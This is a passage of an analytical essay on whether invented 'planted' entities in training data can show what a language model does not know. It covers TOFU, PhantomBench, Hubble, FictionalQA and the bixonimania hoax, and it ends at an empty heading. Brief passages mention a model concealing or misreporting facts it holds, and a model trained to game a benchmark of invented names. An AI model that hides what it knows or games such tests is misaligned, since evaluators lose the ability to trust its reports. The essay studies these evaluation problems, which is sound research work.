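# Whether planted fictional entities can certify what a language model does not know

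## What planted entities are and what it would mean to certify ignorance

Planted entities are people, places, things or terms that researchers invent and insert into a language model's training text. Because the researchers wrote every fact about these entities, they know what the model had the chance to read about each one, and how many times. They keep other invented entities out of the training text, so the model has had no chance to read about them. Researchers use both kinds as ground truth for what a given model does not know, which is otherwise very hard to establish. This matters for testing whether chatbots admit ignorance, whether a model trained on the questions used to test it, and whether a company has made a model forget someone, as it claims.

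### How facts get into a model, and why nobody can list them

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The probabilities depend on its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. During pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and after each batch they adjust the weights to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. The model learns facts only through these adjustments, so it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because a great many of its training texts did. Fine-tuning is the same kind of training on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and experimenters use it to teach an already trained model something new with relatively little compute.

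The number that training pushes down is the loss. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}),$$

the average surprise per token. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds about 0.69 to the sum, and a token to which it gave one in a hundred adds about 4.6. Low loss on a text shows that the model predicted it well. That may be because it trained on the text, or because the text is so ordinary that any competent model would predict it. For this reason Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, compared the loss on invented documents that their models had trained on with the loss on similar documents they had held back.

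In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed pretraining on half-trained versions of the open model OLMo and inserted invented passages, including one about the "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars. At every step they recorded the probability the model gave to certain key phrases. This probability jumped just after the model trained on the passage, then fell as training continued on ordinary text. The jump was largest for the exact wording, smaller for a paraphrase, and smallest for conclusions that combined several sentences. This evidence suggests that a model's knowledge of a fact accumulates in small gains, each of which later training partly reverses.

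A model contains no table of facts that anyone could print out, and asking it what it knows does not help much. In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT how many individual people it knew and got an evasive reply. They then turned to a database that an earlier project had extracted from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by asking for everything about one entity, then about every entity in the reply, and so on. It holds about 100 million statements on some 6 million entities, 1.2 million of them people. The extraction cost more than $14,000, and about three quarters of the statements were right. Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026) point out in *GPTKB Studio* that even this method gives only a lower bound on what the model knows, because another prompt may bring up something else. Fixed lists of test questions reveal even less, since they cover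 only what somebody thought to ask.

One could instead search the training data, if the developer has published it. But a search for "Buffalo Bills" will miss passages that call the football team "Buffalo" or just "the team". To get round this, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, used software to label every mention of every entity in the English Wikipedia, about 400 million mentions, and trained small models on the result. That corpus is about 0.09% of the size of the one used to train OLMo-2, a fairly modest model. Invented entities are attractive because their creators can skip most of this work.

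### Withheld, planted and published

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests models on invented entities that were meant to be absent from their training data. Jung and Gonen built 62,411 terms and names by recombining pieces of real ones. For example, they turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry" and combined "Battle for" with "Wagner" to name a historical event. They discarded any candidate that appeared even once in Dolma, a corpus of 3.4 billion documents, and asked 23 models about the rest. A model can abstain, by declining to answer or replying that the thing does not seem to exist, or fabricate, by supplying details about something it has no knowledge of.

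In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted items at a known dose, which is the number of times an item appears in the training data. They trained matched pairs of models, one on plain web text and the other on the same text with insertions. These insertions included invented biographies that give each person a birthday, a nationality and other attributes. A random draw decided whether an item appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Items that drew zero are withheld twins, which came from the same random process as the planted items but are absent from the training data. The random draw makes the comparison fair, because without it nobody can tell whether a model memorized a sentence because it was simple or because it was frequent.

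Researchers lose that control when they publish an invention on the open web. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eye condition called bixonimania, and she and a team published two blog posts and two mock research papers about it in early 2024. By April of that year, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing it as real. Nobody knows how many copies of the story any model trained on. A chatbot with web search may also have read the posts while answering, in which case its weights may contain nothing about the disease.

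### TOFU

The most convenient example is TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a dataset that Maini, Feng and colleagues released in January 2024. GPT-4 wrote its 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 invented authors. The researchers first tried simply asking for made-up authors, but a trial batch of 50 came out suspiciously alike. Most were born between 1970 and 1980, very often in 1975, and their book titles were full of "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". The final prompt therefore specified each author's birthplace, birth year, gender, genre and parents' occupations, and supplied title words from a dataset of real books.

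An experimenter fine-tunes a model on the 4,000 pairs, then chooses 2, 10 or 20 authors as the forget set, the data that an unlearning method is supposed to remove so that the model behaves as if it had never trained on them. Maini and colleagues are confident that the pretraining data contained no trace of the authors, because the biographies are entirely fabricated. If they are right, each author is a withheld entity for the model before fine-tuning and a planted entity for the model afterwards.

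An entity counts as planted only if the researchers made it up, not merely because it is fictional. Sherlock Holmes is fictional, yet any large model can give his address. The database that Ghosh and colleagues analysed lists 93,779 fictional characters. Maini and colleagues draw the same distinction when they contrast their invented authors with superheroes and with Harry Potter, whom an earlier attempt at unlearning failed to remove completely. Their reason is that a character who appears in so many documents is a poor model for a private person mentioned once on Wikipedia. A planted entity can also become widely documented, as bixonimania shows by now having its own Wikipedia page.

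### Four states that look alike

Suppose someone asks a model where a TOFU author was born, and the model outputs "I don't know" or the wrong town. At least four conditions could produce that reply.

**The model's training text never stated the fact.** This amounts to ignorance only if the model cannot infer the fact from other things it has learned. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and needed a separate category for facts that a model got right by reasoning, although the tests found no sign that the model had stored them. Some designers of invented data try to prevent such inference from the start. In the made-up biographies used in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), each person has six attributes, and no attribute follows from the others.

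**The model saw the fact but did not store it.** Chang and colleagues found that the gain from a single exposure fades, and that enough further training can cancel it. The model is ignorant in this case too, but someone who searched the training data would find the fact and wrongly conclude that the model knows it.

**The model stored the fact but does not retrieve it.** There is plenty of evidence for this, much of it from experiments with invented people. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) used 100,000 synthetic biographies to separate reproducing a text from answering questions about it. When each biography appeared in only one wording, models later answered 9.7% of questions about people whose questions they had not been trained on. With five wordings and shuffled sentences, they answered more than 96.6%, according to the same pair's *Physics of Language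 Models: Part 3.2*. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues taught a model that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. Given the name, the model was no more likely to produce the description than random words.

Real facts behave similarly. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model usually supplies it when given the original Wikipedia passage up to the missing name, or that passage with a question at the end. They count it as known only if the model also usually answers four separate questions, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, leading models of late 2025, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. Letting the models reason before answering cut the failures to 11–12%. For fairly prominent facts like these, a wrong answer from a strong model more often suggests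 that it failed to recall the fact than that it never encoded it.

Fine-tuning can create the same gap between what a model stores and what it can retrieve. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), training on a specialized domain cut a model's score on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz with open answers, from 65.03 to 43.95, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to score answers using a model's internal activations. For 9% of their questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

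A model **conceals** a fact when it retrieves the fact but withholds or misreports it. The reason can be harmless, since a developer may have trained the model to decline questions about private people. But a refusal or wrong answer then doesn't show that the model lacks the fact. Maini and colleagues ask how anyone could know whether the information is gone from a model that always declines to answer questions about a person.

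### Two arguments for reading ignorance off an invented entity

Claims that rest on invented entities come in two forms, which researchers do not always keep apart. The argument from withholding goes like this:

1. The entity is absent from everything the model trained on.
2. What is absent from the data the model can neither know nor infer.
3. The model's behaviour on the entity stands for its behaviour on real things it does not know.

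If the premises about absence and inference hold, the model is ignorant of the entity and every detail it offers is fabrication. Jung and Gonen rely on all three premises. They treat a name without a match in Dolma as non-existent, count any information a model gives about it as hallucination "by definition", and propose their invented entities as a proxy for rare real concepts. The step from absence to ignorance is an empirical assumption. Kirchenbauer and colleagues write that a model should accurately complete large parts of their documents only if it trained on them, but they concede in a footnote that nobody has proved this and that models have completed parts of texts they never trained on. The last premise, that invented entities can stand in for rare real ones, is of most practical interest, because whether a model has heard of the Battle for Wagner matters little in itself.

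The argument from planting starts from items the model did see:

1. The model learned the planted items.
2. The test would find an item that the model had learned.
3. The target, meaning the real fact in question, resembles the planted items in whatever affects learning and detection.
4. The model is not hiding anything.

If all this holds and the test finds nothing on the target, the model is ignorant of it. Chemists use the same reasoning when they add a known quantity of a substance to a sample to check that their assay can detect it. Finding the planted items confirms both that the model learned them and that the test can detect them. If the test misses them, the model may have failed to learn them or the test may have failed to detect them, so finding nothing on the target cannot show that the model is ignorant of it. Even a test that recovers a biography planted 256 times may be useless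 for a fact that appeared only twice in the training data.

### What "certify" demands

Certifying ignorance requires a precise claim about the model, not just a report that a search found nothing. A loosely worded claim can fit more than one of the four states. "The model does not answer questions about this person" is easy to check, but it could be true even if the model had stored all the facts perfectly. "The weights hold nothing from which the model could produce or infer these facts" describes actual ignorance and is much harder to support. Gekhman and colleagues note that researchers have no settled definition of what it means for a model to know something, so whoever issues a certificate must choose a definition and state it.

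It also needs two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of unseen items that a test wrongly reports as seen, and sensitivity is the share of seen items that it correctly reports as seen. Suppose a test has a false positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 10%, and a text has a 50% chance of having been in the training data. If the test reports the text as seen, the probability that it was in the data rises to 91%. If the test doesn't report it as seen, the probability that it was absent rises only to 52%. A negative result is informative only when sensitivity is much higher. At 99% sensitivity, it would raise the probability of absence to 99%. When the planted item is a canary, drawn at random from a known set of alternatives, the false positive rate can be calculated from the draw, but somebody has to measure the sensitivity on items known to be in the data.

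The number of planted items limits the precision of that measurement. If an auditor plants 20 authors, as in TOFU's largest forget set, and detects every one, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence only that the test's sensitivity is above about 86%. This bound applies only to targets that those authors fairly represent.

Last, an outsider must be able to check the assumptions. For example, Wei and colleagues published their training data with the number of copies of each insertion, so anyone can inspect it. But an outsider mostly has to trust that a commercial model's undisclosed training data lacks a certain name. Records of the insertions also can't show whether a planted author resembles a real private person, or whether a model that reports ignorance is doing so truthfully.

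## Whether an invented entity is really absent from the training data

The argument from withholding requires that the invented entity be absent from everything the model trained on. Its name may already belong to a real drug, festival or person, though screening names reduces this risk. The entity may also get onto the web once its makers publish it, and from there into the training data of later models. This risk grows with time and is greatest for popular test sets, because people copy and discuss those the most.

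### How PhantomBench screens its names

Jung and Gonen start from lists of real terms and names, including medical vocabularies, Wikipedia's science glossaries and events recorded in Wikidata. To make a new term, they cut real words at common prefixes and suffixes and join the front of one to the back of another, so "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule". They then replace the first or last half of a real term with words from a pool of real and blended ones. For names, they separate frequent patterns such as "Methods in" from rarer, more specific phrases such as "Intelligent Human", then join a pattern to a phrase. The results include "levamisole dermatitis", "Dock Hill miners' strike" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". They leave out people's names to avoid privacy problems.

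This produced 109,573 candidates. Jung and Gonen searched for each one in version 1.7 of Dolma, which holds 2.6 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code, books and encyclopedias. Their search tool is case-sensitive, so they tried four forms of each name: as generated, with every word capitalized, with only the first letter capitalized, and all in lower case. They removed 31,001 candidates that had at least one match. They then removed more names so that no pattern appeared more than 20 times, which left 62,411.

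Of the names this procedure generated, 28% were already in use, and 5,549 of them had more than 1,000 matches. Recombining real words without searching for the results is therefore likely to produce many names that already exist.

The rejected names also give a hint about how many real ones slipped through. Exactly 3,402 candidates had one match and 1,895 had two, and many of these would have passed if Dolma had been a little smaller. Ecologists have a similar problem when they want to know how many species a survey missed. One standard formula, the Chao estimator, uses the number of species seen once, $f_1$, and the number seen twice, $f_2$:

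$$\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = \frac{3402^2}{2 \times 1895} \approx 3{,}050.$$

By this estimate, at least 3.9% of the 78,572 candidates without a match appear somewhere in text of the same kind. The figure is rough because the formula assumes that sightings are independent, but web pages share copied text.

Jung and Gonen's own checks suggest a similar share. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with web search switched on, whether each of a subset of 2,260 concepts existed. It flagged 104 as real, which is 4.6%, or 4.9% if we exclude the 150 queries that failed or came back empty. They also had Gemini reword each concept without changing its meaning, and searched Dolma for the resulting 6,269 variants. At least one variant turned up for 156 concepts, or 6.9%. Jung and Gonen treat this as an upper bound because some variants mean something different. When they inspected 42 of the flagged concepts,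 13 did not match the original. But the bound covers only the variants Gemini proposed, about three per concept.

Jung and Gonen found more near-collisions in the replies of the models they tested. Asked about a "constantflow element", for example, a model may describe a "constant flow element" without mentioning the change. They found 106 concepts for which a model had swapped in a nearly identical phrase that does occur in Dolma. They inspected 50 of these and judged that in 25 the phrase named the same concept.

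None of this changes an average over thousands of names much. When Jung and Gonen removed the concepts flagged by the web search, the rates they report moved by about a third of a percentage point on average. The problem is more serious for a certificate about a single name. If the flagged share held for the full set, nearly 2,900 of the 62,411 names would belong to something real, and the Dolma search alone doesn't show which.

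An invented name can be vague enough to describe a real entity that has a different name. "Delta Air train crash" has no match in Dolma, but Delta is a real airline and many airports run trains, so a question about it could be a clumsy way of asking about a real accident, which a search for the exact words cannot rule out. Two human raters scored the invented names as less specific-sounding than those of rare real entities, with averages of 2.64 and 3.62 on a five-point scale.

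### What zero matches in one corpus can show

Of the 23 models in the study, only OLMo-7B was pretrained on Dolma v1.7. For that model, zero matches in Dolma is direct evidence that these exact strings were missing from pretraining. However, Jung and Gonen tested the instruction-tuned version of every model, and instruction tuning adds text that a search of Dolma does not cover.

For the other 22 models, the search is a proxy. It would work best if every developer drew documents at random from the same huge pool. In that case, if a phrase occurred on average in three of every 3.4 billion documents, the chance that a corpus of Dolma's size would not contain it is $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. Zero matches therefore make it fairly safe to conclude that the phrase occurs in fewer than one document per 1.1 billion. But a corpus five times as large could still contain as many as 15 documents with the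 phrase.

Developers don't all train on the same text. Jung and Gonen acknowledge that Dolma stops in 2023 and may miss anything coined later, but they tested Gemini 3.6 Flash, a model from 2026. They also tested models with extra training on medical or legal text, and nearly half of their invented concepts are medical. An obscure but real medical term is much more likely to appear in specialist literature than in a general crawl. Dolma is therefore weakest as a proxy for models trained on the most specialized or most recent text.

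String search also has problems. Gottesman and colleagues compared it with their index of labelled entities, and the index did better for 66% to 80% of the entities, depending on the search method. String search missed indirect mentions and returned passages about the wrong thing. At worst, only 27% of what it retrieved was relevant. For someone inventing names, a missed mention is more serious than a false match, because it leaves a real thing in a set that everyone will treat as unreal. A false match only rules out a usable name, which is easily replaced.

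### Asking the web, then asking the model

*Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) studies a technique in which researchers train a model on synthetic documents that present some falsehood as true. To test whether this also makes the model treat unrelated inventions as real, the team made up names such as "tavoxidine", "Xelytic Reasoner" and "Orrenhaus Labs". They searched the web for each name and found no matching entity.

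A web search covers newer text than Dolma, but only pages that are online and indexed on the day of the search. A developer may have crawled a page that its owner has since deleted. Search engines also don't show how many documents they searched, so there is no equivalent of the one-in-1.1-billion bound.

Nutter and colleagues then screened their candidates with the models themselves, before any of the new training. They measured how much probability a model gave to "real" rather than to an alternative such as "fictional" or "imaginary", and averaged this over seven question wordings and several system prompts. A real entity had to score above 50%, and a fictional or made-up one below. Every candidate passed with Qwen3-14B. Llama-3.3-70B misclassified five of the 156, four made-up names and one known fictional entity, and the team removed them.

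This second filter is partly circular. If Llama rated a made-up name as real because it belongs to something the web search missed, removing the name was right. But if the name was new and Llama was wrong about it, removing it deletes an error that a test of honesty should count. With roughly fifty made-up names, dropping four takes Llama's error rate by this measure from about 8% to zero, whatever the reason for the errors.

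The choice of questions has the same flaw. Nutter and colleagues drafted fifteen wordings and kept seven, requiring each to separate real from made-up entities by more than 50 percentage points in the untouched models. They rejected one wording, which asked the model to complete "In truth, X is" with "real" or "not real", because it showed no separation at all. Since they selected wordings that produce a wide gap, the gap they report for the untouched models (87 points for Qwen, 78 for Llama) is not evidence that models are good at spotting invented names.

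None of this undermines their result much, because they measure how far the gap shrinks after training and test each version of a model on the same names and questions. It would matter more if someone used the list to test whether Llama admits ignorance. Screening names with a model other than the one under test would be safer. Qwen, for example, rated all four disputed names as unreal, which makes it slightly more likely that Llama was wrong about them.

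### Publication puts an end to absence

Maini and colleagues had reasons to think that no model had been trained on text about TOFU's fictional authors, but those reasons do not apply to models trained since the dataset's release in January 2024. The dataset is on the open web, and other researchers have built on it. For example, in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the same fictional authors, ten for each. Such derived datasets restate the invented facts in varied wording, and similar variation made the facts in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies retrievable.

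Feng and colleagues avoided the problem by running this test on Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model released before TOFU existed. Dates are better evidence than any search, because a model cannot have trained on a text that did not yet exist, even if its developer never discloses the training data. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) similarly describe the training cutoff as a strict boundary beyond which a model cannot give accurate information without consulting outside sources.

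Using a model that predates the invented entities limits the tester to old models. Phi-1.5 dates from 2023, so we may learn little from it about the systems people use now. Its date also shows only that it was not trained on the text of TOFU. TOFU's 200 invented authors have realistic names, so a few may well share a name with a living person, and the model could have read about that person.

Newer models have to be checked again, because text about TOFU's fictitious authors could have entered their training data. If the developer has published that data, searching it for a few distinctive sentences would be a start. Otherwise, one can question the model before fine-tuning it on TOFU. If it reproduces an author's biography in detail, the set has leaked. If it doesn't, the text may still have been in its training data, but the model may have retained too little to answer.

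PhantomBench will also become less reliable over time. Jung and Gonen think a fixed list of concepts might eventually end up in training data, and they plan to release both the list and the code that generates it.

### Bixonimania

The invented eye condition bixonimania shows how quickly an invention can spread beyond its inventor's control. Almira Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show her students how text travels from the web into a language model, as she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She aimed to get the word into Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that many developers use for training. She made up a researcher at a non-existent university, because she thought academic sources carry more weight, and also used the word in a few blog posts.

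The first blog post appeared on 16 March 2024. Two papers followed on 26 April and 6 May on a preprint server, where scientists post work before peer review. They described discoloured eyelids caused by blue light from screens. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", the funders included the Galactic Triad, and the methods section included a statement that the paper was made up. Osmanovic Thunström expected a human or a filter to catch the fabrication. She also doubted that the blog posts would have any effect, because there were so few.

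In April 2024, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Smithsonian magazine, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions that only described the eyelid symptoms and exposure to blue light. Osmanovic Thunström recalls that when she described symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out the other possibilities.

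A journal article then repeated the claim. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), published in November 2024, reported on 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. One sentence in its discussion presents bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition and cites a reference for it. The editor retracted the article on 30 March 2026 after *Nature* contacted the journal, as Tangermann recounts in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*. The notice, which the journal lists as Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2026), *Retraction*, gives three irrelevant references as the reason, one of them to a fictitious disease, and records that the authors disagree with the decision.

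The chatbots may have learned about bixonimania in training or found it by searching the web. Many accounts assume they learned it in training. The OECD entry *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, whose text the site labels as AI-generated, attributes the false answers directly to the chatbots' training data and the way they generate responses, but offers no evidence for this.

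The timing makes live search the better explanation for the early answers. If the April date is right, those answers came at most about six weeks after the first blog post and four days after the first preprint. Developers normally need months to crawl the web, filter the text, train a model and release it. Copilot was also part of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Neither Smithsonian magazine nor Scientific American reports whether the chatbots searched the web before answering, so this is an inference from the dates.

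Only some of the answers are evidence that a chatbot had access to text about bixonimania. Copilot's remark about a rare and intriguing condition contains nothing specific to bixonimania, and a model that had never come across the word could have produced it. Gemini's mention of blue light matches the invented definition, so it probably came from one of the posts, unless the question had already mentioned blue light. The evidence is clearest when a chatbot brought up the name by itself. Nobody would arrive at "bixonimania" by guessing, so those systems had access to the text, from one source or the other.

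By 2026 both routes were open, and the answers had become harder to interpret. Tangermann reports that ChatGPT told *Nature* that bixonimania was probably made up, then said a few days later that it was real. Ordinary randomness in the output could explain the change, as could a web search that ran on only one of those days. The Columbia Journalism Review found that chatbots are inconsistent about when they search. Many articles about the hoax have since appeared online. A chatbot that calls bixonimania fake today may be repeating them, so its answer doesn't show that it can recognize a disease it knows nothing about.

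Osmanovic Thunström's team could have run a cleaner experiment fairly easily by questioning each model with search switched off and putting the same questions to a model released before 16 March 2024, which could not have trained on the blog posts. They could also have made up a second disease and never published it. If a chatbot described that disease just as confidently, the posts would not be the cause of its confidence.

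### Ways to keep an entity absent

The simplest remedy is to invent new names for every test. Jung and Gonen recommend this and designed their procedure so that others can rerun it with different starting lists. A name generated after a model's training ended cannot have leaked into its training data, so the only remaining risk is that the name was already in use. More than a quarter of their first batch was, so every new batch needs its own search. New batches also make scores harder to compare over time, since one batch may sound more plausible than another. And a developer could train a model on names from the published procedure until it learned to reject anything that looks recombined. The model would then do well on new names without recognizing the limits of its knowledge any better.

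A test can also use real events that are too recent for the model to know. The Decoder describes LiveBrowseComp, a set of 335 questions that each depend on at least one fact from the 90 days before the question was written. The facts come from sources such as film databases and earthquake catalogues, and the set excludes events that made world news. Because the answers are real, the test does not depend on the assumption that an invented entity behaves like a rare real one. But the questions become outdated as soon as developers train on newer text.

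Keeping the list of invented names private can delay their entry into training data but may not prevent it. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the tester has to send the names there to ask about them, and the developer may store the queries and train on them. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check the work. The tester can partly solve this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the list, a short fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct the names. When the tester later releases the list, anyone can use the hash to confirm that it is the original. The names are then no longer reliable for testing new models, which may have trained on the published list.

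A fully searchable training corpus gives the best evidence, provided it includes the fine-tuning data and the search can find more than exact strings. Gottesman and colleagues needed five days on eight high-end GPUs to label the entities in 3.6 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Dolma is about 700 times larger, so at the same speed it would take those eight GPUs around ten years, or 800 of them about five weeks. A large company could afford that, but most university groups could not. The companies with the strongest models do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot search it.

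Researchers who train their own models need less assurance that an invented entity is absent from the training data. Wei and colleagues randomly chose which biographies to plant and which to withhold, so any accidental match with a real person was equally likely to fall in either group. A few such matches add noise to the comparison without favouring either group. The argument from withholding lacks this protection because it depends on the particular name being absent.

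## Whether a model can guess facts it was never shown

The argument from withholding also assumes that a model can neither know nor infer facts that are absent from its training data, which is true of only some facts. A model that has never read about Dora Sloan, one of the invented people in Hubble, cannot work out her 32-character identifier, but it can make a good guess at her nationality. Its guesses may also improve if it has trained on text about other people from the same source.

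### Learning one invention from another

Feng and colleagues found signs of this with their 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the invented authors in TOFU. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, then tested it on held-out ones. Accuracy on the held-out questions clearly rose, even though facts about one invented author should not help with another. Their graph's accuracy axis runs from 47.5% to 60%, so the gain was probably around ten percentage points. They attribute the gain to spurious correlations, meaning regularities across the whole dataset. A model may therefore seem to remember a forget set it never trained on.

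The result has two other possible explanations. Phi-1.5 may have become better at answering multiple-choice questions, which a control group of questions on an unrelated subject would have shown. It may also have trained on the same authors it was tested on. Feng and colleagues write that the questions concern distinct people, but each author has ten questions, and they do not say whether they kept each author's questions on the same side of the split. If they drew the questions at random, 500 questions would cover about 189 of the 200 authors.

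FictionalQA avoids both problems. For this dataset, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o invent 100 events and write 15 documents about each, in styles from news reports to corporate manuals. They trained models on ordinary web text mixed with the documents for two thirds of the events, but never on the questions. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on questions about those events rose from 31.9% to 45.3%. Its accuracy on questions about the remaining events, whose documents were not in its training data, rose nearly as much, from 30.5% to 43.4%. Training on web text alone did not improve accuracy.

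The most likely cause is that one generator wrote everything, and generators tend to repeat the same details. In the trial batch of 50 authors that Maini and colleagues rejected, GPT-4 often chose 1975 as the birth year and August as the birth month, and it gave most of the authors a university education and a "magical" writing style. A model fine-tuned on 40 of them would have had a good chance of guessing the birth years of the other ten.

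Varying the prompts makes generated fiction less repetitive, but some repetition remains. Kirchenbauer and colleagues gave GPT-4o random words and a year for each event and told it to avoid science-fiction themes such as time travel. They still got many duplicate questions, and they suspect that the documents overlap more than intended. They could not identify what the trained model had picked up from the documents. The held-out questions it newly answered correctly had no unusual overlap in names or words with the training material.

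A model can also learn patterns in a generator's output without training on any of the planted text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues mention that Llama 3's developers reportedly trained it on output from Llama 2. Testing a model on entities that a closely related model generated would therefore be unwise.

### Clues in the name and in the question

Hubble's biographies contain both guessable and unguessable facts. Wei and colleagues drew each person's nationality and occupation from YAGO, a database of real-world facts, and then chose a name, birthplace and university to suit the nationality. They drew birth dates, email addresses and identifiers at random. The matching makes the biographies realistic, but it also allowed Hubble's standard models, which were never trained on the biographies, to often guess the nationality from the name alone. A model that always answers "United States" will also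 sometimes be right, because that is the most common nationality in the set.

How easily a model can guess a missing fact depends on the prompt. Some of Wei and colleagues' prompts give only the name, while others give the whole biography up to that fact. A model that has read that Sloan was born in Phoenix, Arizona, hardly needs to have memorized her nationality to guess it.

A model can infer even more from names made of real words. If someone asks about PhantomBench's "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", a model can reply, from the name alone, that it sounds like a festival of short films in Melbourne, probably horror. That reply is reasonable, but Jung and Gonen's rule would penalize it because it counts any information about an invented concept as hallucination. A made-up founding year is much better evidence of fabrication.

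Badly chosen options can let a model guess the answer to a multiple-choice question. One FictionalQA question asks who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper" phenomenon. The options are "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright". Llama-3.1-8B initially chose "tie". After training on documents about other events, it chose Thomas Bright, the only person on the list. "Western and Eastern" is an option in almost a third of the questions, and the model often picked it before training. After training, the model correctly answered 183 held-out questions that it had previously got wrong. On 54 of those, it had chosen "Western and Eastern" before.

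Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried to remove guessable questions by asking GPT-4o to answer each one without the document and dropping those it got right. After they also removed duplicates, 3,036 of the original 7,500 questions remained. GPT-4o was a sensible choice for this check because it was also the generator, and a model should be good at guessing what it would write. But they ran the check before adding the answer options, which came from a pool of answers to other questions. They have since released a second version, in which a newer model wrote the wrong options for each question and then tried to answer the resulting questions with and without the source text.

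### How much a right answer proves

We can measure guessability in bits. If a model without the fact would give the right answer with probability $p$, a right answer carries

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

bits of evidence that the model has the fact. A random eight-digit number has $10^8$ possible values, so guessing it correctly has a probability of one in 100 million, and a right answer carries about 26.6 bits. A nationality drawn evenly from 200 carries 7.6 bits. That is the most it can carry on average, because an uneven distribution makes guessing easier. If a quarter of the people are American, "United States" carries only 2 bits when it is right. If the name makes the model 80% sure that the person is American, it carries 0.3.

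Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has learned a fact, and that it will always answer correctly if it has. A correct answer raises that chance to only 56% if the fact is a nationality the model could have guessed 80% of the time, but to nearly 100% if it is an eight-digit number.

The format of the question can eliminate most of this evidence. Hubble's identifiers contain 122 random bits, but in one of Wei and colleagues' tests the model has to pick the right one from ten candidates. A right answer then provides only 3.3 bits of evidence, as it would for any other fact with ten equally plausible options. In the example above, it would raise the probability to 91%. Asking several questions can make up the difference if the questions are independent, because their bits add up. Questions about one person rarely are, since knowing a birthplace makes the nationality easy to guess.

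A right answer about a random number is excellent evidence that the model has learned it, but a wrong answer may only mean that the model could not retrieve it. Hubble's models could choose a memorized identifier from a list and could complete it when given the rest of the biography, but they could not produce it from the name alone.

### Measuring guesswork instead of assuming it

Test designers often correct for guessing by assuming that a model without the fact picks at random, which gives 25% on four options. It is better to measure how often such a model is right. If $b$ is that share, $s$ is the observed score and $k$ is the share of facts the model has learned, then $s = k + (1-k)b$, and so

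$$k = \frac{s-b}{1-b}.$$

In FictionalQA, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of $b$. Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.3% on the events it had trained on. Setting $b$ to the nominal chance rate of 25% gives an estimate that it learned 27% of the facts. Using its score on the same questions before training, 31.9%, lowers the estimate to 20%, and using its final score on events it never read about, 43.4%, lowers it to 3%. Even 3% may be too high, because the questions about the trained events were slightly easier from the start. The score rose by only half a percentage point more on trained events than on held-out events, with a margin of error of more than three points.

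This doesn't prove that the model learned nothing specific about the events. The formula assumes that a model that has learned the fact always picks the right option, but some options in FictionalQA are nearly synonymous. One question offers both "shared suffering" and "shared suffering and humanity", and only the first counts as correct. A model that had learned the fact could easily choose the second and be marked wrong.

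Giving the same questions to a never-exposed model corrects for clues in the names, base rates and poor answer options. Testing the exposed model on withheld twins corrects for what it learned from the other planted items, such as the generator's habits, which the never-exposed model had no chance to learn. Hubble has both baselines, and its models trained on planted biographies found the withheld ones more predictable than the standard models did.

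An outsider testing a commercial model usually has no unexposed copy of it. The best substitute is to generate new twins with the same procedure after the model's release and ask the model about them. This works for invented people, but nobody can generate a twin of a real person this way.

### Whether there is anything to know

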